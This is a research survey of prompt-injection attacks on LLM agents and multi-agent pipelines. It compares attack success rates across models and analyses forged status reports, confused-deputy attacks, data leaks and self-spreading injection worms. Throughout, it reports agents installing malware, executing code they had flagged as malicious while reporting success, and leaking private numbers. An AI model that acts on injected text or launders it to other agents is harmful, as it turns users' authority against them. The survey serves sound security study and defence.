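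Ignoring an injection isn't necessarily worse than refusing it, and Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore injections. But if the agent doesn't mention the attack, neither the user nor anyone who might remove it learns that the document contains one. Failed attacks are also hard to interpret, because the agent may have correctly identified the text as data, or it may have been processing something else and could obey the next version.

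### Rates on newer models

The overall results below use one fixed piece of injected text and count only runs in which the agent read it. They come from Guo and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o only on tool use.

| Model | Coding | Office workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
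| Grok-4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 43.6% |

The best models almost never obeyed this text. Gemini-3.1-Pro, released in February 2026, obeyed it about two-thirds of the time in two of the three areas, so newer models are not necessarily resistant.

GPT-5-mini failed about a fifth of the time on coding and office work but never on tool use, and GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.6 have a milder version of the same pattern. The tool-use tests adapt AgentDojo, which researchers have used since 2024, so developers may have trained their models on similar attacks. That would fit the attack memorisation that Ye and colleagues suspect. But the goals and tools also differ between the three areas, so the table isn't enough to establish the cause.

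### Injections close to the user's task

In many tests, the injected instruction is unrelated to the agent's task. For example, a user might ask for a workshop announcement based on planning notes, and an injection in the notes might tell the model to print a single unrelated word. A model could reject this instruction just because it is irrelevant. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the injection instead tells the model to write the announcement with a starting time of 11 a.m. rather than 10 a.m. They call this near-target prompt injection because the outcome the attacker wants is close to a legitimate one.

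For each task, Gong and colleagues began with a correct answer and had a language model propose altered versions, along with instructions requesting them. One set of alterations made the answer wrong, and the other made it harmful, for instance by adding a private phone number that the user had asked to leave out. A comparison set used fixed goals from existing benchmarks, most of them unrelated to the task. Every model received the same instructions and a system message warning that the retrieved document was untrusted. The researchers also ran each task without an injection and excluded errors that the model made anyway.

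The next table gives the share of language tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Fixed goal | Wrong answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
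| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Every model did worse on both kinds of near-target attack. Meta-SecAlign-70B was specially trained against prompt injection, but it still gave the attacker's wrong answer in more than a third of tasks. For every model, one attempt at a wrong answer succeeded more often than three attempts at a fixed goal. The gap was most striking on a code-completion dataset, where GPT-5.6 Sol never followed the fixed goals but accepted a wrong line of code in 56.6% of tasks.

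Another language model judged these outcomes, so the figures contain some error. Three human experts checked samples of the attacks and verdicts. By majority vote, they found that 91.3% of the supposedly wrong answers were wrong and 86.7% of the supposedly harmful ones were harmful. In 91% to 93% of cases, they agreed with the judge about whether an attack had succeeded. Errors of that size can't explain a difference between 0.4% and 33%.

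The results for agents are less clear. On AgentDojo, wrong-action attacks succeeded within three attempts in 7.5% to 32.4% of cases, depending on the model, while attacks with fixed goals succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9%. Some of this gap may come from a difference in scoring. Gong and colleagues counted a near-target attack as successful once the agent made the specified tool call, but a fixed-goal attack had to pass the benchmark's own check on the state of the environment.

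The two columns on the right also measure different damage from the first column. In one agent example, the attack raises a recurring payment from 50.0 to 51.0, while the corresponding fixed goal is to change the user's password. Gong and colleagues show that resistance to one set of goals does little to predict resistance to another. They don't claim that an attacker determined to change the password would do better with a near-target attack.

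This fits the earlier suggestion that models reject some commands simply because they are irrelevant to the task. The low rates for fixed goals therefore do not reliably predict results in cases like the caterer's website, where an honest report would also recommend someone.

### False answers credited to a tool

An attacker can also mislead a model by supplying a false fact and a reason to believe it, without giving any command. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how a model's belief in an answer depends on where the answer seems to come from. In their opening example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of the correct answer, 127. The model can use that number, reject it or redo the calculation.

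They described the result with a formula that separates what the model already thought from the effect of the suggestion. Let q be the model's probability for an answer before the suggestion and p its probability afterwards. For a suggested answer v and another answer y,

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w · log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ

Here φ is the push the suggestion gives to v, and w is the weight the model gives its earlier opinion. A perfectly rational reasoner would have w = 1. In nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, w was between 0.30 and 0.85 when the suggestion came as a sentence from the user, and between 0.00 and 0.44 when it came as a tool result. All nine models gave less weight to their earlier opinion when the suggestion came from a tool.

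The models also accepted more wrong answers from tools than from users. For the same wrong number, the odds of acceptance were about 3.4 times as high when it came from a tool for one small Qwen model, and about 107 times as high for Llama-3.1-70B. The tool's name made little difference, but the wording of a user's message mattered more. The models accepted a wrong number less often when the user said "I believe the answer is" than when the user said that a calculator had shown it, with a median gap of about 18 percentage points.

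In the second comparison, the model has no proof that a calculator was involved. It responds to a claim about the source, and anyone who controls the text can make that claim. The instruction hierarchy doesn't address this problem because it ranks sources of commands, while these models trusted tools more than users for facts. That trust is sensible for a working calculator, but much less so for a web search that returns a stranger's claims.

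Checking an answer did not reliably protect the models either. Kawada and Kellis asked twelve models to judge proposed solutions to logic puzzles, and separately let them use the same proposals when answering the puzzles. When a model had correctly rejected a solution in the first test, it still adopted that solution in the second 93% to 100% of the time. This closely parallels the earlier finding that agents can identify an injection and then do nothing about it, although these models were given false answers rather than commands.

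The models also accepted wrong answers more often when those answers were already plausible to them. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, against 6.4% for comparable wrong answers. This may help explain the near-target results, because Gong and colleagues found that models gave the altered answers probabilities much closer to the correct answer's than they gave the fixed goals. The connection is only suggestive, since Kawada and Kellis tested false answers to arithmetic, logic and science problems, not injected commands. If it holds for agents, an orchestrator would be most at risk from a subagent running on the same model, because that subagent's mistakes would already be plausible to it.

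### Two public competitions

Researchers who write their own attacks may miss the ones that work. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security, has tried to avoid this by offering prizes to the public. In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues reported an earlier competition that tested tool-using agents but did not require attackers to hide what they had done. They found that a model's resistance to attack depended more on its developer and training than on its general ability.

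The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the three-week competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each, participants saw a conversation in progress and could write one piece of outside material, such as the body of an email. Code usually checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

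Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was highest for tool use (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Resistance did not correlate significantly with scores on a difficult science test (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), which agrees with the earlier competition. The co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models the Arena tested. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they could not have deliberately favored a particular company.

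The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which complicates comparisons between models. When they later replayed a set of successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Reasoning may therefore help somewhat, but this result comes from one model, and Gemini had the worst attack success rate despite having reasoning on.

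The replay also showed that attacks on strong models transfer better than attacks on weak ones. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. When a strong model resists attacks gathered from weaker ones, that is therefore very little evidence that it is secure. Of all the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

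### Why the Arena's rates are called an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants knew far more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and could see which tools the agent had used. They also knew exactly which action to cause, including details such as the identifier of an email. Someone planting text on a website would have to guess most of this. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output.

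The term is reasonable as a comparison with ordinary attackers, but the rate isn't a strict limit. Participants had only one turn to influence the agent and could not build on its response. An attack that wasn't concealed counted as a failure even when the agent had done the damage. The rate also averages over novices and experts, and a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information could therefore succeed considerably more than 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5.

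The Arena also does not measure how often people attack agents in practice. Surveys of injections on real web pages are one source of evidence for that.

### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the Arena's lowest success rate, p = 0.005, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. This probability passes 50% at the 139th attempt. An agent that reads thousands of emails or web pages a day gives attackers many opportunities, although most of them contain no attack.

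Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, at the extreme, that attacks always succeed on one task in 200 and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 0.5%, and so is the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds, because repeating the attack on the same task never changes the result. Variation between tasks always makes the formula overestimate this chance.

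Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about 7 scenarios should have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, so the comparison is rough, but a few scenarios clearly accounted for most of the failures.

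The effect is smaller in the near-target tests. A single attempt to get a wrong answer from GPT-5.6 Sol on a language task succeeded 15.9% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 40.5% of the time, but Gong and colleagues measured 33.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives 21.1%, and they measured 19.2%.

Attackers benefit from learning between attempts. Arena participants saw how the agent responded, changed their text and reused whatever worked. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Successful attacks on several models also rose sharply partway through the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues link some of these rises to the discovery of a text that worked widely. After such a discovery, the earlier average success rate is a poor predictor of whether the next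 attempt will succeed.

An attack that has worked once is far more likely than average to work again. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half succeeded again. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is about a hundred times the average attack success rate for that model. A substantial share of the replayed attacks still failed, so running each attack only once gives a noisy measurement.

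The 39% figure therefore illustrates scale. An attacker who sends the same weak text a hundred times may have almost no chance of success, while one who has already found a working text may need only one or two tries.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat defences that had passed fixed tests. The low attack success rates on the newest models don't show whether those models would resist such attackers, because Guo and colleagues used a single unchanging text for their table of eight models, and Gong and colleagues fixed all their attacks in advance. The near-zero rates for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 show that those models resist these particular attacks, and the near-target results show how much a different set of attacks can change the rates.

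The Arena tested models against people who adapted their attacks, but its 13 models all date from 2025. Its organisers intend to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Developers have begun to use it before releasing a model. Reflection AI lists both the Arena and a public bug bounty for indirect injection among the outside tests of its Beam model.

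## Experiments in which one agent's report misleads another

Several research teams have tested attacks that pass from one agent to another in messages. They used small systems in which one agent reads the attacker's text and another can do damage.

### False status reports

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked systems built with AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for connecting agents. They distinguish between the content an agent sends back, such as the text of a web page, and what they call metadata, which consists of status reports, error messages and progress notes. In the caterers example, the menus are content, while a note that the booking page failed to load is metadata. An orchestrator relies on metadata to decide what to do next. It is supposed to react to an error by trying something else,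 so an attacker can steer it with a false error message.

In the main experiment, a user asks the system to open a web page containing text from an attacker, who controls none of the agents. The text is written to look like a report about the state of the task. The subagent that opens the page passes the report on as genuine, and the orchestrator responds by having an agent run the attacker's code.

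The team tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, all of which are now old. They ran every combination of system, model, user request and version of the text ten times. For comparison, they tried three injection texts from earlier research and also simply asked the systems to perform the malicious action.

| System | False status report | Older injections | Direct request |
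|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The first column averages over models whose rates differ widely. MetaGPT ran the code 90% of the time on GPT-4o and 2% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The simple means of the per-model rates range from 49% to 77% and don't match the published averages, presumably because the models had unequal numbers of runs. Other ways of delivering the text gave averages between 3% and 77%, so the 45% to 64% range applies to one version of the attack.

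GPT-4o never carried out the malicious action when a user asked for it directly, and it refused outright 72% of the time. Yet systems running on GPT-4o executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of runs. The two Gemini models were much less resistant to begin with, accounting for 61 of the 67 cases in which a direct request worked.

In the logs, systems sometimes ran code that one of their own agents had recognised as dangerous. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noticed that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent then executed it.

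### The confused deputy

Triedman and colleagues describe their attack as a confused deputy problem, the security problem that David C prefers as a comparison for prompt injection. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. It was acting partly on its own authority and partly on the user's, and had no way to determine which applied to the request.

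Agents have the same weakness in a less predictable form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that whether an agent misuses its authority is probabilistic, that this authority is spread over people, orchestrators, subagents and outside services, and that the misleading request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. In its example, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot tell that the user never agreed to pay anything.

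It is not obvious which agent is the deputy in Triedman and colleagues' attack. They call the subagents that pass on the false report deputies. In Hardy's story, though, the deputy is the program with the dangerous permission, which corresponds to the agent that can run code. The subagent that reads the page has no such permission, but the attack works through it because the orchestrator trusts its reports.

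*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the term more narrowly. If R is the set of permitted pairs of user or agent and resource, a confused deputy attack requires

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. An example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent can open the personnel database. By this definition, the attack through a web page doesn't qualify, because the user may run code on their own computer and the attacker is not a user of the system at all. The broader sense is more useful for prompt injection, in which an outsider typically borrows the authority of a legitimate user.

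### A harmful request from a peer agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model will carry out a request from another agent that it refuses from a person. They gave 18 models, the newest from July 2025, command-line access to a computer and tried to make them install malware. The request came from a user who typed it, from hidden text in a document the agent looked up, or from a second agent that had read such a document and passed the command on. The team used six versions of the prompt and ran each up to three times.

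They called a model vulnerable if the attack succeeded in even one run. By that standard, every model failed when the request came from a peer. A model that complied once in 18 runs counts the same as one that always complied. Their detailed results allow a finer count, over the 108 pairs of model and prompt.

| Route | Vulnerable models | Successful pairs of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
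| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Passed on by a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

Both counts show a difference between documents and peers, and for some models it is large. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted all six prompts when they appeared in a document but ran the malware for five of them when a peer agent made the request. Claude Opus 4 ran it for one prompt in a document and for five from a peer. The gap between users and peers is only about seven points.

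Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. They regard the sender as the only relevant difference between the conditions, but the prompt's wording and the system message also changed. In the first two conditions, the command came with insistent text meant to make the model comply, and several models recognised it as malicious. The calling agent sent only the command, which may have looked less suspicious. The receiving agent also had a different system message, which told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations.

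A follow-up with three of the models supports the same conclusion. The team replaced the command line with a tool for checking whether another computer responds. Attacks typed by a user or hidden in a document could still make the agent misuse this tool, but the request from a peer failed on all three models because the receiving agent picked out the computer's address and discarded the rest. If models simply trusted their peers, the peer's request should have worked at least as well as the document. Without the insistent text, the model apparently used a narrow tool sensibly but followed whatever the command specified when the tool was unrestricted. When the team switched to a more flexible tool, the peer's request again succeeded on all three models.

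### Trust in peers, or obedience to whoever gives the task

In Lupinacci and colleagues' system, the receiving agent's only user was its peer. It may have obeyed because the message arrived where a user's would, rather than because it came from another AI system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes confused deputy failures between agents to this kind of obedience, since developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Anthropic intends this obedience up to a point. Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude subagent should treat the orchestrator as its operator or user.

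Testing how often models comply when a user types the same bare command to an agent with the same system message would help to settle the matter. If they complied equally often, peers would have no special status. The existing results are more consistent with obedience, because users succeeded nearly as often as peers despite the more suspicious wording. Guo and colleagues' results are also consistent with obedience, because GPT-5.4 often obeyed their injected text at the end of the user's request, with no other agent involved.

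Models also don't accept everything a peer tells them. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system in which ordinary code supervised a researcher, a validator and an executor. The researcher and the validator ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The researcher retrieved and summarised a document containing a forged approval. The validator, which didn't know where the summary came from, then decided whether the executor could act on an email database. The team ran 36 legitimate tasks and 24 unsafe ones, three times each.

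The forged approval never got an unsafe task through, but it caused the validator to block between 49% and 59% of legitimate tasks. When another call to the same model first removed the forged claim from the summaries, the validator blocked only 7% of legitimate tasks but approved about 4% of unsafe ones. The paper's abstract also reports a second attack that succeeded in every undefended trial. For that attack, however, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with code that forged an approval without consulting a model, so the result is not evidence about what models trust.

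The validator's job was to look for problems, whereas the receiving agent's job in Lupinacci and colleagues' test was to complete operations. Whether a model accepts its peers' reports thus seems to depend a lot on the job the developer gives it. Safin and colleagues tested one model with one kind of forgery, so a more plausible report might have been more effective.

The apparent identity of the sender can also matter. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes cases from systems built on 2026 models, including one in which an orchestrator running on GLM-5.2 gave extra trust to subagents from its own model family. This is consistent with the probing results, in which models represented their own replies as assistant text even inside tool tags. In another case, one subagent inspected an untrusted file without running it, and a second carried out a riskier check, which the orchestrator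 treated as authoritative. The file was harmless, but the same preference would have led the system to run a harmful one. These cases don't show how common such behavior is.

### A resistant orchestrator with a weak subagent

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that has to get through several agents. Their orchestrator has one subagent that queries a company database and another that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when working for a user with the right privileges. An attacker without those privileges plants text in the public table and waits for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question that makes the database agent retrieve that text.

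The database agent then has to fetch the private numbers and pass them on with the request to send them. The orchestrator must accept that request and the email agent must carry it out. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. They ran each of five models 3,000 times, using the same model for every agent in a run.

GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers in roughly 1 in 13 to 1 in 4 queries, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its layout. The rate was 1 in 20 to 1 in 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in 56 to 1 in 17 for GPT-4.1. The attack worked once on o4-mini and never on Claude Sonnet 4.

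The most informative experiment combined the least resistant model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-4.1-mini was the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 ran the subagents, no attack succeeded in four of the six settings, and at worst one query in 84 leaked the numbers. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the subagents, between one query in 16 and one in 6 leaked them, although Claude Sonnet 4 had resisted every attack when it filled both roles. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the injected instruction in a way that obscured its purpose, so the text the orchestrator received showed no sign of an attack.

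This is the clearest demonstration of boundary laundering so far. A subagent's rewriting may weaken an injection or make it harder to recognise. Deliberate rewording weakened the attacks that Ye and colleagues tested, but here rewording that nobody had asked for helped the attacker. Results from one pair of models can't show which effect is more common, but they show that a resistant orchestrator is not enough to prevent an attack.

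### Small trials and the lack of repetitions

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) describes much smaller trials, mostly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Three agents and a channel for human input took turns in a group chat for up to ten messages, and the team ran each test three to five times. Attempts to extract a secret from one agent mostly failed. In the one case where an agent revealed it, the others did not repeat it. Prompts meant to make the agents break simple rules, such as a ban on numbers, succeeded 0% to 40% of the time.

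The team also tested agents connected through A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different developers communicate. A root agent passed requests to subagents, including one that held a secret and another that could read files. The team ran six prompts five times each. Three never succeeded, and the others succeeded once, twice and all five times. Repeating one of the unsuccessful prompts up to 15 times worked in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate success rates well, since an attack that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about once in 20 tries. The prompts also came from the user, so these trials mainly test direct injection and whether a root agent forwards it.

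Qiao and colleagues ran a more substantial test of how an orchestrator picks its helpers. Each A2A agent publishes a card that describes what it does. The researchers generated 106 flight-booking requests and had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose from a list that included two nearly identical booking agents. Differences in the agents' names and descriptions that were unrelated to their abilities swayed the choice 84% to 98% of the time. The cards contained no commands, but as with the caterer's website, the model relied on a party's description of itself.

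No one seems to have published results from repeating the experiments by Triedman, Lupinacci or Naik and their colleagues on models released in 2026. Even the papers from 2026 often use older models. The best current models almost never obeyed the fixed commands that Guo and colleagues tested in files and messages, so the success rates from 2025 may well overstate how often the same attacks would work now. But resistance to such commands may not extend to a false report from a subagent.

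### A new class of attack, or the old one a step later

Triedman and colleagues argue that their attack, control-flow hijacking, is a new threat distinct from indirect prompt injection. They say that indirect injection targets the reasoning of a single agent, whereas control-flow hijacking targets the coordination between agents by corrupting metadata, and succeeds where injection fails. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, go further and write that such a failure "cannot occur in single-model systems", though their comparison of tool and agent channels used different attack texts for each channel. Naik and colleagues instead describe their attack as a single indirect prompt injection that compromises several agents. On this view, the system loses the information about where a text came from, as a single agent does, but one step later.

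Triedman and colleagues found that older injections almost never worked on the multi-agent systems where their new text did. They did not try the new text on a single agent, so their results don't show that the threat is specific to systems of several agents. The difference may come from the texts themselves. The older ones tell the agent to do something unrelated to its task, while a false status report looks like an obstacle to the task itself. Gong and colleagues found a similar gap with a single agent when they compared unrelated goals with goals close to the user's task. Triedman and colleagues also mention that Jonathan Walker used similar inputs in 2024 against Anthropic's computer-use agent, which is a single agent.

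The claim about control flow has problems too. In one of the AutoGen configurations, the agents act in a fixed order, and no orchestrator chooses which goes next. The attack still succeeded 58% of the time, so redirecting an orchestrator can't be essential to it. Greshake and colleagues had also already shown in 2023 that injected text could change which services a single application called.

Triedman and colleagues' formal definition supports the second reading as well. It represents a run as a sequence of actions by agents A₁ to Aₙ, one of which processes the attacker's document d′:

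A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → actions chosen by the attacker

Nothing here requires a second agent. If n = 1, the definition describes an ordinary indirect injection.

Even a single agent can make planted text look trustworthy by rewriting it in its own notes. Coding agents condense their conversation when it grows too long, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) reports that this can turn planted text into a false record of an approval. The false record appeared at every conversation length tested. Whether the agent then ran the attacker's command varied from run to run and depended on how prominent the command was in the summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents with stored memories, where a remark from a conversation can lose its attribution and later pass for an established fact. This contradicts Paul and Nandy's claim, because the problem arises when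 something rewrites the text and discards its provenance, which does not require a second agent.

The second reading therefore better explains the cause of the results. Solving role confusion in a single model would still not solve the problem. A model that treats a web page as a user's message despite its tool tag has the correct information and fails to use it, whereas an orchestrator reading its subagent's report doesn't have that information. Even if the orchestrator identified every role perfectly, it would correctly attribute the report to its subagent and miss that a stranger's web page had influenced it.

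Triedman and colleagues are also right that tests of individual agents can miss the danger. Naik and colleagues tested a system running entirely on Claude Sonnet 4, and the results did not indicate how that model would perform as an orchestrator for GPT-4.1-mini.

### What a fair test would hold constant

To measure how much of the vulnerability carries over from one agent to several, an experiment should change only how the injected text reaches the acting agent, and keep the text, the acting model, its tools and its task the same. In one condition, the acting agent itself reads the page containing the text. In a second, a subagent reads the page and the acting agent sees only the subagent's report. In a third, the acting agent receives the page's exact words labelled as the subagent's report. The third condition would separate the effect of the sender from the effect of rewriting.

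For the condition with a report,

P(success) = P(report carries the attack) × P(agent acts | report carries the attack)

The second factor measures how readily the agent accepts its peer's report, and the product measures how dangerous the whole system is. If a study measures only the product, readers can't determine whether a high value comes from an orchestrator that readily accepts reports or a subagent that passes everything on.

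None of these studies meets the standard. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) makes a related comparison between a group of robots controlled through one shared language model call and a group with a separate call for each robot. Separate calls reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it. This shows that not sharing a context window helps somewhat, but it doesn't isolate what happens when one agent reports to another.

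Naik and colleagues came closest to such an experiment. They attacked the database agent on its own, then with an orchestrator between it and the user. In both cases, the attacker aimed to copy the private data into the public table. The next table gives the number of queries per successful attack across three sizes of database, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system.

| Model | Attacker knows the layout: agent alone | Attacker knows the layout: with orchestrator | Layout unknown: agent alone | Layout unknown: with orchestrator |
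|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6–7 | 4 | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10–12 | 8–10 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| o4-mini | 42–84 | 16–100 | 250 to no success | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10–15 | 9–12 | no success | 78–500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3–4 | 3–4 | 23–39 | 24–62 |

Adding an orchestrator gave little protection and often made the attack somewhat easier. The largest change was for GPT-4.1 when the attacker didn't know the layout, although the highest numbers in the table are based on only a few successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly more resistant in the same setting.

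The comparison still doesn't measure carry-over. The database agent reads the injected text and can also copy the data, so the attack can succeed without misleading the orchestrator. In the version with an email agent, the attack does have to pass from one agent to another, but its goal is also different. Changing the goal had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4, which copied the data in up to one query in nine but never emailed it. Its database agent often recognised the injection as malicious when the text mentioned an email address, and Naik and colleagues suspect this comes from training against phishing.

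## Experiments on instructions that spread through a group of agents

An injection that misleads an orchestrator through a subagent's report has to get past one agent boundary. To spread, an injection must make each agent it reaches act on the text and also put the text, or something with the same effect, into a message or file that another agent will read. In the caterers example, the orchestrator acts on the website's line when it books the wrong caterer, but the attack ends there unless the orchestrator also repeats the line to another agent, such as the one that handles the accounts.

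An agent can pass on injected text without carrying out the harmful action. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading text on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. Restricting which commands the agents could run prevented the harmful action in every trial, but agents still passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. For similar reasons, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats spreading as separate from misdirecting an orchestrator.

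Researchers borrow the vocabulary of disease and call an agent infected once it has taken up the text and is likely to pass it on. If an infected agent meets k clean agents and infects each with probability p, the average number of new infections it causes is

R = k × p

The infection grows while R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is above 1, and dies out if R stays below 1. An injection that usually fails can therefore still spread if agents have enough contacts. For example, if the injection succeeds in a quarter of contacts (p = 0.25), the infection grows when each infected agent contacts more than four others.

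### The first worms and Prompt Infection

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a worm that spread between email assistants. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), each recipient's assistant took in the worm's text and sent it on to its own contacts, without anyone clicking on anything. The same year, Xiangming Gu and colleagues placed an altered image in the memory of one simulated agent, and it spread through conversations between pairs of agents to over a million others. In both studies, the surrounding software stored incoming material unchanged, so the models did not have to do all the copying themselves.

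Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) with the first demonstration of injections that copy themselves across connected agents. The agents in *Prompt Infection* worked in a fixed order. The first read an email, a PDF or a web page containing the injection, and later ones had jobs such as summarising and editing. All the agents ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari paired 120 user requests with attacks meant to spread a scam, a malicious link or false content, which gave 360 combinations. These attacks succeeded if the last agent's answer to the user contained the malicious content and didn't reveal the injection. A fourth attack, data theft, had to take over at least three agents with different tools.

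For comparison, Lee and Tiwari used an injection that gave the second agent an instruction but did not copy itself further. When every agent could read the whole message history, copying raised the success rate of the first three attacks by 13.92% on GPT-4o and by 209% on GPT-3.5. For data theft, copying helped with three agents, but with more agents the non-copying injection did better by 8.48% on average. They suggest that having to reproduce the text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake.

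Self-copying mattered more when agents could read only part of the history. Self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often in this setting than when agents could read the full history, because the chain ended if one agent failed to pass the text on. Attacks that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

Lee and Tiwari also argue that more capable models are not necessarily safer. Their attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5, which more often garbled the text or did nothing useful. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. They conclude that GPT-4o was better at recognising injections but more dangerous once compromised. The claim about danger is well supported for these two models, but the claim about recognition is doubtful, because the percentages cover only failed attacks and GPT-4o resisted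 less often overall.

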